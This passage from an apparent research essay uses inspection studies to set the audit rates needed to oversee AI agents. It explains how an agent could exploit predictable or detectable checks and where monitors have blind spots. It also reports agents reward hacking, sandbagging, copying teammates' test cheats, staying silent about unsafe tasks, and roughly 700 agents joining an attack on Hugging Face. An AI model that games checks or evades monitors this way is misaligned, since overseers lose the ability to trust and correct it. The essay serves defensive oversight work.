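A check should look like ordinary operation until the agent has acted. Public transport companies face a related choice with ticket inspectors. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) explains that uniformed inspectors deter fare dodgers because passengers can see them, while inspectors in plain clothes may catch more offenders but deter fewer. An overseer can get some of both benefits by announcing the check rate and hiding the individual checks. Similarly, Su's design for personal AI agents in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) tells the agent how its pay and permissions work but picks the claims to audit at random. Su argues that predictable audits are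 equivalent to no audit for an agent that games them, although even a fixed schedule protects the actions it covers.

An agent can exploit an audit schedule even if it can detect only some of the checks in advance. Suppose the overseer checks 10% of actions, and half of these checks cause a delay that the agent notices before it acts. When there is no delay, the chance of a check is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, which is just enough to deter the agent. If 60% of the checks cause a delay, that chance falls to 0.04/0.94, or 4.3%, and the agent misbehaves whenever there is no delay, which is 94% of the time. The overseer can prevent this by adding the same delay to some unchecked actions, or by checking only after the agent has acted.

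## What happened when inspections were predictable: evidence from air quality, nursing homes and restaurants

Many inspectors follow schedules that the people they inspect can look up or guess, so researchers can test whether people exploit the schedules. Because inspectors usually see behavior only during an inspection, researchers have used satellites, payroll records and shoppers posing as ordinary customers to find out what happens the rest of the time.

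### A published schedule

US counties have to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Between 2001 and 2013, about 42% of the monitors for these particles ran only one day in six, because daily monitoring costs almost twice as much. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar of monitoring days before each year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate particle levels around 1,193 of these sites on every day of the cycle. Little else follows a six-day cycle, so a difference between monitored and unmonitored days almost certainly comes from the monitoring. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

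The gap didn't appear around sites that monitor every day, or around monitors for pollutants that have no legal limit. It also closed when sites that monitored one day in six shut down. Pollution then rose on what would have been monitoring days and barely changed on the others, so people had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days, not just moving it to other days.

The gap was over 7% in counties where the previous month's particle level had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap where the air was far cleaner than the limit. Local governments face penalties when a county exceeds the limit, and they seem to have contributed to the gap. They were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days. Plants' ability to shift production probably mattered too, since large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product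 plants, which usually run well below capacity and can easily adjust when they produce.

Zou couldn't observe who reduced their emissions, and the satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m. A gap of 1.6% barely distorts the records, because it puts the true average only about 1.3% above the monitored one. With a gap of 7%, the true average is nearly 6% higher, enough to change whether a county near the limit passes.

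In September 2025, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* examined the same practice, using other pollution measurements to compare days when monitors were running with days when they weren't. Pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that run every third day, and about 4% higher at sites that are supposed to run daily. Of the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18% would fail the national standards if the EPA took the gap into account. The evaluation didn't find malicious behavior at any specific site.

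Zou, by contrast, found no significant gap at sites that run every third day. The results probably differ because Zou compared scheduled days with unscheduled ones, while the inspector general's comparison also seems to include days when a monitor should have been running but wasn't. Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so the sampling schedule can't explain their 4% gap. The inspector general warned that local agencies could switch monitors off when they expect bad air. Monitors may also break down more often in dirty air.

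The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that the EPA share the schedule only with monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and that it regularly screen sites against independent pollution measurements. The EPA agreed to both recommendations and has completed the first. But local agencies still have the schedule, and the pattern of air quality warnings suggests that local governments are among those exploiting it. Screening is more robust because it can reveal a gap whatever its cause.

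### Unannounced inspections that people can see coming

State inspectors must visit US nursing homes at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. Nursing homes are never officially told the date in advance, but 74% of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Gandhi and colleagues found similar regularity in inspections of New York restaurants, mines, public housing and drug factories.

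The nursing home study combined inspection dates with daily payroll records, patient assessments and Medicare death records, and compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle. Its measure of effort combines staffing with care practices, such as how rarely a home gives patients antipsychotic drugs. Effort spikes during the inspection and stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check whether problems have been fixed. It is then low until the next inspection becomes likely.

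The share of patients who survive the next four weeks follows the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort is associated with 5.4% lower mortality. Apart from the week of the inspection, effort varies by only about 0.15 standard deviations over the cycle, so the death rate changes by less than 1%. Even so, the deaths add up over a whole country. Patients' predicted survival, based on their health before admission, hardly changed over the cycle, which suggests that the pattern was not caused by sicker patients arriving at certain times. Homes in states with shorter cycles also increased their effort sooner, as expected if they were reacting to the approaching inspection.

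Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nearly all the improvements nursing homes make for an inspection disappear as soon as it ends. But patients admitted to homes with higher inspection ratings were less likely to die. Inspections that homes prepare for can therefore exaggerate how good the homes are and still show which ones are better.

Gandhi and colleagues then used a model to calculate what other schedules would achieve. The current inspections save an estimated 886 lives a year compared with no inspections. The same number at completely unpredictable times, with a constant hazard rate, would save 978, while inspections on fixed dates would save 771. The unpredictable schedule does best because effort rises quickly when the risk of an inspection goes from nothing to a few percent a week, and more slowly after that. Switching to it would save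 about as many additional lives as making inspections 10% more frequent. (Gandhi and colleagues put this figure at 12% in a 2025 version of the paper.)

Random timing would also leave the regulator slightly less informed, because some homes would go a long time without an inspection. On a scale where 100% is perfect knowledge of a home's quality, the regulator's average would fall from 56.3% to 54.8%. The loss is small partly because almost half of the variation in quality is permanent, so the regulator can still tell from an old inspection which homes are usually good. These results come from simulations, though, and the homes in the data faced an inspection risk of around 2% a week only briefly, while it was rising. They might respond differently if it stayed at that level for years.

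A business can also learn that an inspection is coming by watching its neighbors. In Los Angeles County, hotels, grocery stores and food courts often contain several food businesses. Inspectors come unannounced, but if they visit several businesses at one address on the same day, all except the first may know they are coming. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared different inspections of the same business, using 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious ones, when a business was the only one inspected at its address that day.

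So a few hours' warning at most made a measurable difference. The full effect of surprise is probably larger, because the first business is still surprised when inspectors visit several. Inspectors didn't decide at random when to visit only one business, but Makofske found that poor results at the previous inspection don't explain the difference. The difference could also arise because inspectors are less thorough when they have several kitchens to visit.

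### Experiments that changed the schedule

Two field experiments avoid these uncertainties by assigning schedules at random. The one in Chile concerned hake, an overfished species that vendors may not sell in September, when it breeds. The fine for selling it then was $200, about two weeks' earnings. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) arranged with the government to set the inspection schedules for street markets in 2015. Vendors work in groups that move between markets on set days of the week. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekdays at the same hour, and 44 groups on days that varied at random. Another 23 groups had no inspections.

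Shoppers working for the researchers then visited stalls about 900 times and tried to buy hake. Predictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 6 percentage points compared with no inspections, a drop that could be due to chance. Unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19 points, and the difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.036).

Within weeks, vendors learned to sell more hake in markets and on weekdays where they hadn't encountered an inspector. Some hid the fish, and others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected areas were using one of these tricks.

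More frequent inspections didn't reduce sales further. Two visits a week cut sales by 7 percentage points, compared with 16 for one visit, although this difference could be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned from the extra visits what inspectors overlooked. Their model implies that this effect is temporary and that frequent inspections eventually work better, but the ban lasted only a month.

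The other experiment tested police checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned police stations to one of two checkpoint strategies or to no checkpoints. Some stations always set up their checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, at the same time and usually on the same weekday. Others rotated at random among their three best roads.

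Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 29% and deaths by 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. (The paper's abstract gives 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but the results section gives those figures for both strategies combined.) After two weeks, police at fixed checkpoints were catching slightly fewer drunk drivers per night than police at rotating ones, even though the fixed checkpoints were on the best road for catching them. Many drivers had probably switched to another route.

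The difference between the strategies is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Rotation also covers more roads, so surprise may not be the only reason it worked better. Duflo and colleagues calculate that concentrating on one road can work better if drivers already know how such campaigns work. In that case, the best campaign would last only 21 days, with 75% of the checkpoints on the most popular road, because it would mainly serve to show drivers that a crackdown had begun.

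### How much predictability costs

The gaps in air pollution and restaurant violations are hard to compare with the other results, because they don't show what unpredictable inspections would have achieved. For the other three settings, one can estimate how much of the benefit disappears when the same number of checks becomes predictable:

| Study | Benefit if predictable | Benefit if unpredictable | Share lost |
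|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, nursing homes (simulated) | 771 lives a year | 978 lives a year | 21% |
| Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, fish markets | 6-point drop in stalls selling hake | 19-point drop | 69% |
| Duflo and colleagues, checkpoints | no significant effect | 29% fewer night accidents, 30% fewer deaths | roughly 50–88% |

The last two rows are imprecise, but the difference probably comes from how easily people can change their behavior. A nursing home can't double its staff for a single day without great expense, so it starts preparing well before a fixed date, and patients benefit in the meantime. A fish vendor can avoid a predictable check just by selling the hake at a different market, and a driver by taking another road.

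Average effects can also hide strong reactions among the people with the most to gain. The average gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was small because most places had no reason to adjust their pollution to the monitoring schedule, but it was more than four times as large in counties that risked failing the air quality standard.

### What carries over to AI agents

None of these percentages applies directly to an AI agent. The vendors wanted to make money and avoid fines, and the nursing homes wanted good ratings, but an agent may have no comparable motive. If its behavior is oblivious, meaning that it does not respond to the checks, a predictable schedule does less harm.

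If an agent has a reason to avoid checks, it would probably behave more like the fish vendors than the nursing homes, because it can change its behavior with almost no effort. It is harder to say how fast it would learn a schedule. The vendors needed several weeks of visits, but an agent with no memory of past checks might never learn it, and one that can read the overseer's calendar would know it from the start.

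The studies show that checks can be predictable even when their dates are kept secret. An overseer can test its own schedule the way Gandhi and colleagues tested the regulators' schedules, by using past records to work out how the chance of a check depends on the time since the last one.

The overseer can also look for a gap in behavior, as researchers did for air pollution using satellite data. If the agent's logs are complete, the overseer can secretly review a random sample of past unchecked actions and compare their error rate with that of checked actions. If 1% of checked actions and 1.5% of unchecked ones are bad, reviewing about 7,700 of each gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a relative gap of 1.6%, like the average one in air pollution, would take about six million reviews of each.

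## Applying the bounds to AI agents: imperfect reviewers, linked agents and automated monitors

Comparing checked actions with unchecked ones is useful only if reviewers can tell a bad action from a good one. Most of the calculations so far are based on two assumptions, that reviewers can always do this and that the agent is a single party whose mistakes spread to nobody else. Neither assumption is safe for AI agents, and dropping them changes the number of checks an overseer needs.

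### Reviewers who miss things

If a reviewer recognizes a bad action with probability s, an overseer who checks a fraction q of all actions catches each bad one with probability qs. A reviewer who checks 1% of actions and recognizes 80% of the bad ones therefore catches the same share as a perfect reviewer who checks 0.8%. On average, the agent takes 1/(qs) bad actions up to and including the first one caught, which is 125 in this example and 100 for a perfect reviewer at the same 1% check rate. To say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad actions is below p, the overseer needs about 3/(ps) clean checks instead of 3/p.

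The size of s depends heavily on who reviews and what they are looking for. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task) in agents' logs. It caught only 71–81% of the sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs below its ability, and all the sandbagging cases were synthetic. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats in programming tasks. People who approve an agent's commands one by one can do far worse, like the testers who refused a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

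| Reviewer | Bad actions caught | Bad actions up to the first catch, q = 1% | Check rate that deters an agent with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer, cheating on tests | 99% | 101 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5, reward hacking | 98% | 102 | 5.1% |
| AI models, sandbagging | 71–81% | 123–141 | 6.2–7.0% |
| Testers at a permission prompt | 13.6% | 735 | 37% |

The last column ignores false alarms, which weaken deterrence because the agent then risks a penalty even when it behaves. Let f be the probability that the reviewer calls an acceptable action bad. Good behavior then earns the agent −qfL on average, and a bad action earns it g − qsL, where g is its gain and L its loss if caught. It does better by behaving only if

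q(s − f) > g/L.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. The study that OpenTools describes had 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With the same reviewer, the ratio of false alarms to catches rises as bad actions get rarer. If one action in a thousand is bad, a reviewer with an s of 98% and an f of 1% who reads a million actions will catch 980 bad ones and raise 9,990 false alarms.

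An overseer who wants to learn which reference rule is best can tolerate some random error. Say the reviewer gets both kinds of verdict wrong with the same probability f, so that s = 1 − f. When two rules disagree about an action, the check then favors the right one with probability s and the wrong one with probability f. The measured difference between the rules is therefore, on average, s − f times the true one. This divides the precision of every check by the same factor, and the 2 ln N/ε² rule becomes

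m = 2 ln N/(ε²(s − f)²).

For 100 rules and an excess loss of 0.05, the overseer needs 3,700 checks if the reviewer is always right, 5,800 if the reviewer is right 90% of the time, 10,200 at 80%, and 92,000 at 60%.

Adding similar reviewers does not fix errors that always fall on the same kind of action. If an agent's bad actions come in five equally common kinds, and the reviewer always recognizes four of them and never the fifth, the average s is 80%, the same as for a reviewer who misses one bad action in five at random. An independent second opinion would cut the random misses from 20% to 4%, but even ten reviewers with the same blind spot would miss every action of the fifth kind. The effective check rate for that kind is zero, so the overseer learns to approve it, and an adaptive agent that discovers the gap can misbehave there without risk.

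The difference between reward hacking and sandbagging suggests that s varies by kind of misbehavior, so an overseer should measure it separately for each. One way is to plant known bad actions among those the reviewer sees. If the reviewer catches 75 of 100 planted actions of one kind, the true s for that kind is probably between 66% and 82%. This method can't measure s for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of.

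### Cheating that spreads

Many AI systems now consist of several agents that read one another's work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code and passed the faulty test.

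Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed, however, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and each agent saw its six neighbors' code from the previous round, without labels showing whether it had passed. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. In this setting, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on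 which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. The AI reviewer rejected nearly all of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. This lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. Early warnings worked much better. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 when one honest teammate had given a warning and 2 when two had.

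A check is therefore worth much more if it comes before teammates can see the work. At a copying rate of 94%, an accepted cheat in a team of 16 would lead about 14 others to cheat. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would help. The experiments don't show how often cheating starts in real teams, because most used a planted cheat and all used the same kind of faulty problem.

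Linked failures also make it matter how an overseer spreads its checks. Take a million actions by 100 teams of 100 agents, with 100 actions per agent. Cheating has reached 44% of the agents in one team, who cheat in everything they do, and everyone else is honest. Here are three ways to use 10,000 checks:

| What the overseer reads | Chance of finding any cheating |
|---|---|
| Everything one random team did | 1% |
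| Everything one random agent in each team did | 44% |
| A random 1% of all actions | practically 100% |

Reviewing one agent's whole session takes less effort per action than reviewing scattered actions, because the reviewer has to understand the context only once. But 100 actions by the same agent provide much less information about the whole system than 100 actions scattered across it. Using a separate coin toss to decide whether to check each action avoids this problem, and the regret bounds still hold when agents copy each other, provided the agents don't react to the checks.

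After finding a cheating agent, the overseer should check its neighbors. At the rates in these networks, a check on an agent with a cheating neighbor is 22 times as likely to find another cheat as a check on an agent without one. The overseer should add these follow-up checks to its random checks rather than take them from the same budget, because otherwise it would check agents elsewhere less often. It should also leave the follow-up results out of the average, because including them would overestimate the rate of cheating.

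### Teams that learn to stay silent

Agents that read each other's work could also report what they see. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during cybersecurity evaluations communicated through an unintended message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the transcripts it reviewed, the evaluation group METR found no agent that had tried to alert a human. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) recount the incident in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* and ask which audits would teach a team of agents that stays silent to report.

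In their game, each unsafe task has k witnesses, and a report by any one of them stops it. The team earns a reward for every completed task, unsafe or not, so a report reduces everyone's reward. The overseer audits agents at random and fines any that stayed silent. Suppose all the witnesses share one policy, stay silent with probability p, and decide independently. If the unsafe tasks are worth B in total and the expected fines under complete silence come to D, the team's expected reward is

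J(p) = Bpᵏ − Dp.

The reward is 0 if everyone reports and B − D if everyone stays silent, so reporting is better once D exceeds B. But training changes p in small steps. When the team is almost always silent, lowering p by a small amount x loses about kBx, because any of the k witnesses might now stop the task, and saves only Dx in fines. A silent team therefore stays silent unless D exceeds kB.

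If a task is worth 1 and each of four witnesses faces a fine of 5, reporting becomes the best policy once the overseer audits each witness more than 5% of the time. But training leads a silent team to report only if the audit rate is above 20%. At an audit rate of 7.5%, a team whose members stay silent more than 72% of the time learns to be completely silent.

The overseer can avoid this factor of k if the witnesses of each task have separate policies. It first concentrates audits on one group of witnesses until they learn to report. Their reports stop the tasks, so the remaining witnesses no longer gain from silence and need few or no audits.

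Casheekar and Tangirala tested the idea on small neural networks, with 64 agents, all initially silent, and 128 tasks in each game. When audits followed this step-by-step logic, 57% of unsafe tasks went through, compared with 99.98% when the same audit budget covered all agents equally. In a separate test, the agents shared one network and acted on a single random draw, so they all reported or stayed silent together. The agents learned to stop unsafe tasks and complete legitimate ones in all 48 of these runs, but in none of the 48 runs with independent draws. This result fits the explanation for the factor of k.

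The better audits were still far from reliable, because only 22 of 192 runs brought unsafe completions below 1% while completing at least 90% of legitimate tasks. The networks were also much simpler than language models. But the results show that spreading audits evenly can be a poor way to correct habitual silence, even though it is a good way to measure the rate of bad behavior.

### When checks are also the training signal

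If developers train an agent on the checked actions, the check rate determines how often the agent sees a reward. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new state and a reward that the agent always sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with a second process, the monitor, that either reveals or hides each reward. A hidden reward appears as a blank but still counts toward the total the agent is supposed to maximize. For example, a human supervisor who gives the rewards might leave, but the task and the rewards the supervisor would give stay the same.

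In the inspection game, a bad action benefits the agent if nobody checks it. In a monitored process, the reward for the task itself is the same whether or not the agent sees it, so what the agent learns while the monitor is on also applies while it is off. But an agent that recorded every unseen reward as zero would learn to avoid a shortcut with a true reward of −1 while the monitor was on and to treat it as harmless while the monitor was off.

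The effect of leaving an AI agent's actions unchecked depends on how its developers use those actions in training. If they leave an unchecked action out, it gives the agent no feedback. If they score it automatically, for example by whether the agent's code passes its tests, a trick that fools the tests earns a reward whenever no reviewer looks. Training then creates the incentives of the inspection game, even though the developers never intended to reward the trick.

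Kazemipour and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates each reward and adds a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen that reward and β is a constant. The bonus leads the agent to try actions whose rewards it has rarely seen. At a check rate of 1%, the agent needs about 100 times as many actions to become as certain of a reward as it would if every action were checked, because it sees the reward only when there is a check.

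If nobody ever checks a certain kind of action, its bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep trying it forever. The algorithm therefore assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to gold bars and another to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never observe which, so it takes the gold. A second part of the algorithm keeps the agent from giving up too early on rewards that are merely hard to observe, by making it explore until it has seen them often enough.

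The algorithm learned faster than earlier ones in more than four dozen benchmarks, and faster still when the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked. An overseer could therefore help a cooperative agent learn by explaining when checks happen, although an agent with a reason to misbehave could exploit the same information. The theory covers problems with a finite number of states, which is far from how developers train language models. But it gives another reason to check every kind of action at least occasionally, because an agent can't learn the value of an action that nobody evaluates.

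### Human checks on an automated monitor

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers deploy internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows these layers, and the system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

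Thorough reading is expensive even when software does it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, though some of the money went toward analyzing the message board. METR was still unsure whether its AI assistants had described the other agents' behavior truthfully.

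Human checks can help settle such doubts. Suppose one action in a thousand is bad, and a monitor reads all million actions and catches 98% of the bad ones. At the ratio of false alarms that OpenTools reports, the 980 catches come with 1,470 false alarms, so confirming every flag takes 2,450 checks. That leaves 7,550 of the original 10,000 checks for reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions.

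The monitor has missed only 20 bad actions, and these random checks have a 14% chance of finding any of them. If all 7,550 checks find nothing, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 400 bad actions got past the monitor. The overseer can measure the monitor's accuracy much faster by planting bad actions. If the monitor catches all of 300 planted cases, the overseer can say with the same confidence that the monitor misses less than 1% of that kind. The random checks are still worth making because they can find kinds of misbehavior that the overseer didn't know to plant.

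Vaid used random review in a similar way to measure cheating. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct. After a revision, at least 99.4% were correct in each of the next six experiments.

A second reader that is also an AI model may miss some of a monitor's weaknesses. If the agent, the monitor and the second reader all come from the same model, they may share blind spots. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators working within AI companies test whether monitors cover every internal deployment, whether they would detect an agent acting on its own, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted.

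### Which requirement decides the number of checks

The overseer in the earlier example has a million actions and 100 reference rules, and wants an average excess loss of at most 0.05 per action. The agent gains 1 from a bad action and loses 20 if a check catches it. Reviewers are right 90% of the time about both good and bad actions, so s − f is 0.8.

To deter bad actions, the check rate has to be above 0.05/0.8 = 6.25%, which means more than 62,500 checks. To learn good rules for an agent that changes S times at unknown moments, the overseer needs

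m = 2[(S + 1) ln N + S ln(eT/S)]/(ε²(s − f)²).

For S = 1, this comes to about 30,000 checks. The same random checks can serve both purposes, so the overseer needs only as many as the larger of the two numbers.

| Requirement | Perfect reviewer | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 50,000 | 62,500 | 83,300 |
| Learning, no changes | 3,700 | 5,800 | 10,200 |
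| Learning, 1 change | 19,200 | 30,000 | 53,400 |
| Learning, 2 changes | 33,600 | 52,600 | 93,500 |
| Learning, 3 changes | 47,700 | 74,500 | 132,000 |
| Learning, 4 changes | 61,400 | 95,900 | 171,000 |
| Learning, 20 changes | 266,000 | 416,000 | 740,000 |

Reviewer errors multiply the number of checks needed for deterrence by 1/(s − f) and the number needed for learning by 1/(s − f)². Learning therefore requires more checks than deterrence once the agent changes four times if reviewers are perfect, three times if they are right 90% of the time, and twice if they are right 80% of the time. With fewer changes, deterrence requires more.

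The learning figures are worst-case upper bounds, but the deterrence figure is a minimum if the gain and loss are correct, so deterrence probably determines the number of checks needed more often than the table suggests. Logging the agent's updates also makes this more common. If the overseer knows when each change happened, learning requires more checks than deterrence only when there are ten or more changes.

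At 62,500 checks, these reviewers would also raise about 6,000 false alarms. If a second reviewer looks at each flagged action and both have to agree, false alarms fall to about 600, provided the two make independent errors. This adds only about 6,000 reviews when bad actions are rare. The pair catches 81% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The difference between these rates is still 0.8, so the deterrence floor stays the same.

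The original budget of 10,000 checks is enough only to learn about an agent that never changes. So few checks would deter an adaptive agent only if its loss when caught were more than 125 times its gain. An automated monitor that reads everything could make up the shortfall for the kinds of misbehavior it recognizes. Only human checks can deter the kinds it misses, so the 6.25% floor still applies to the actions the monitor clears.
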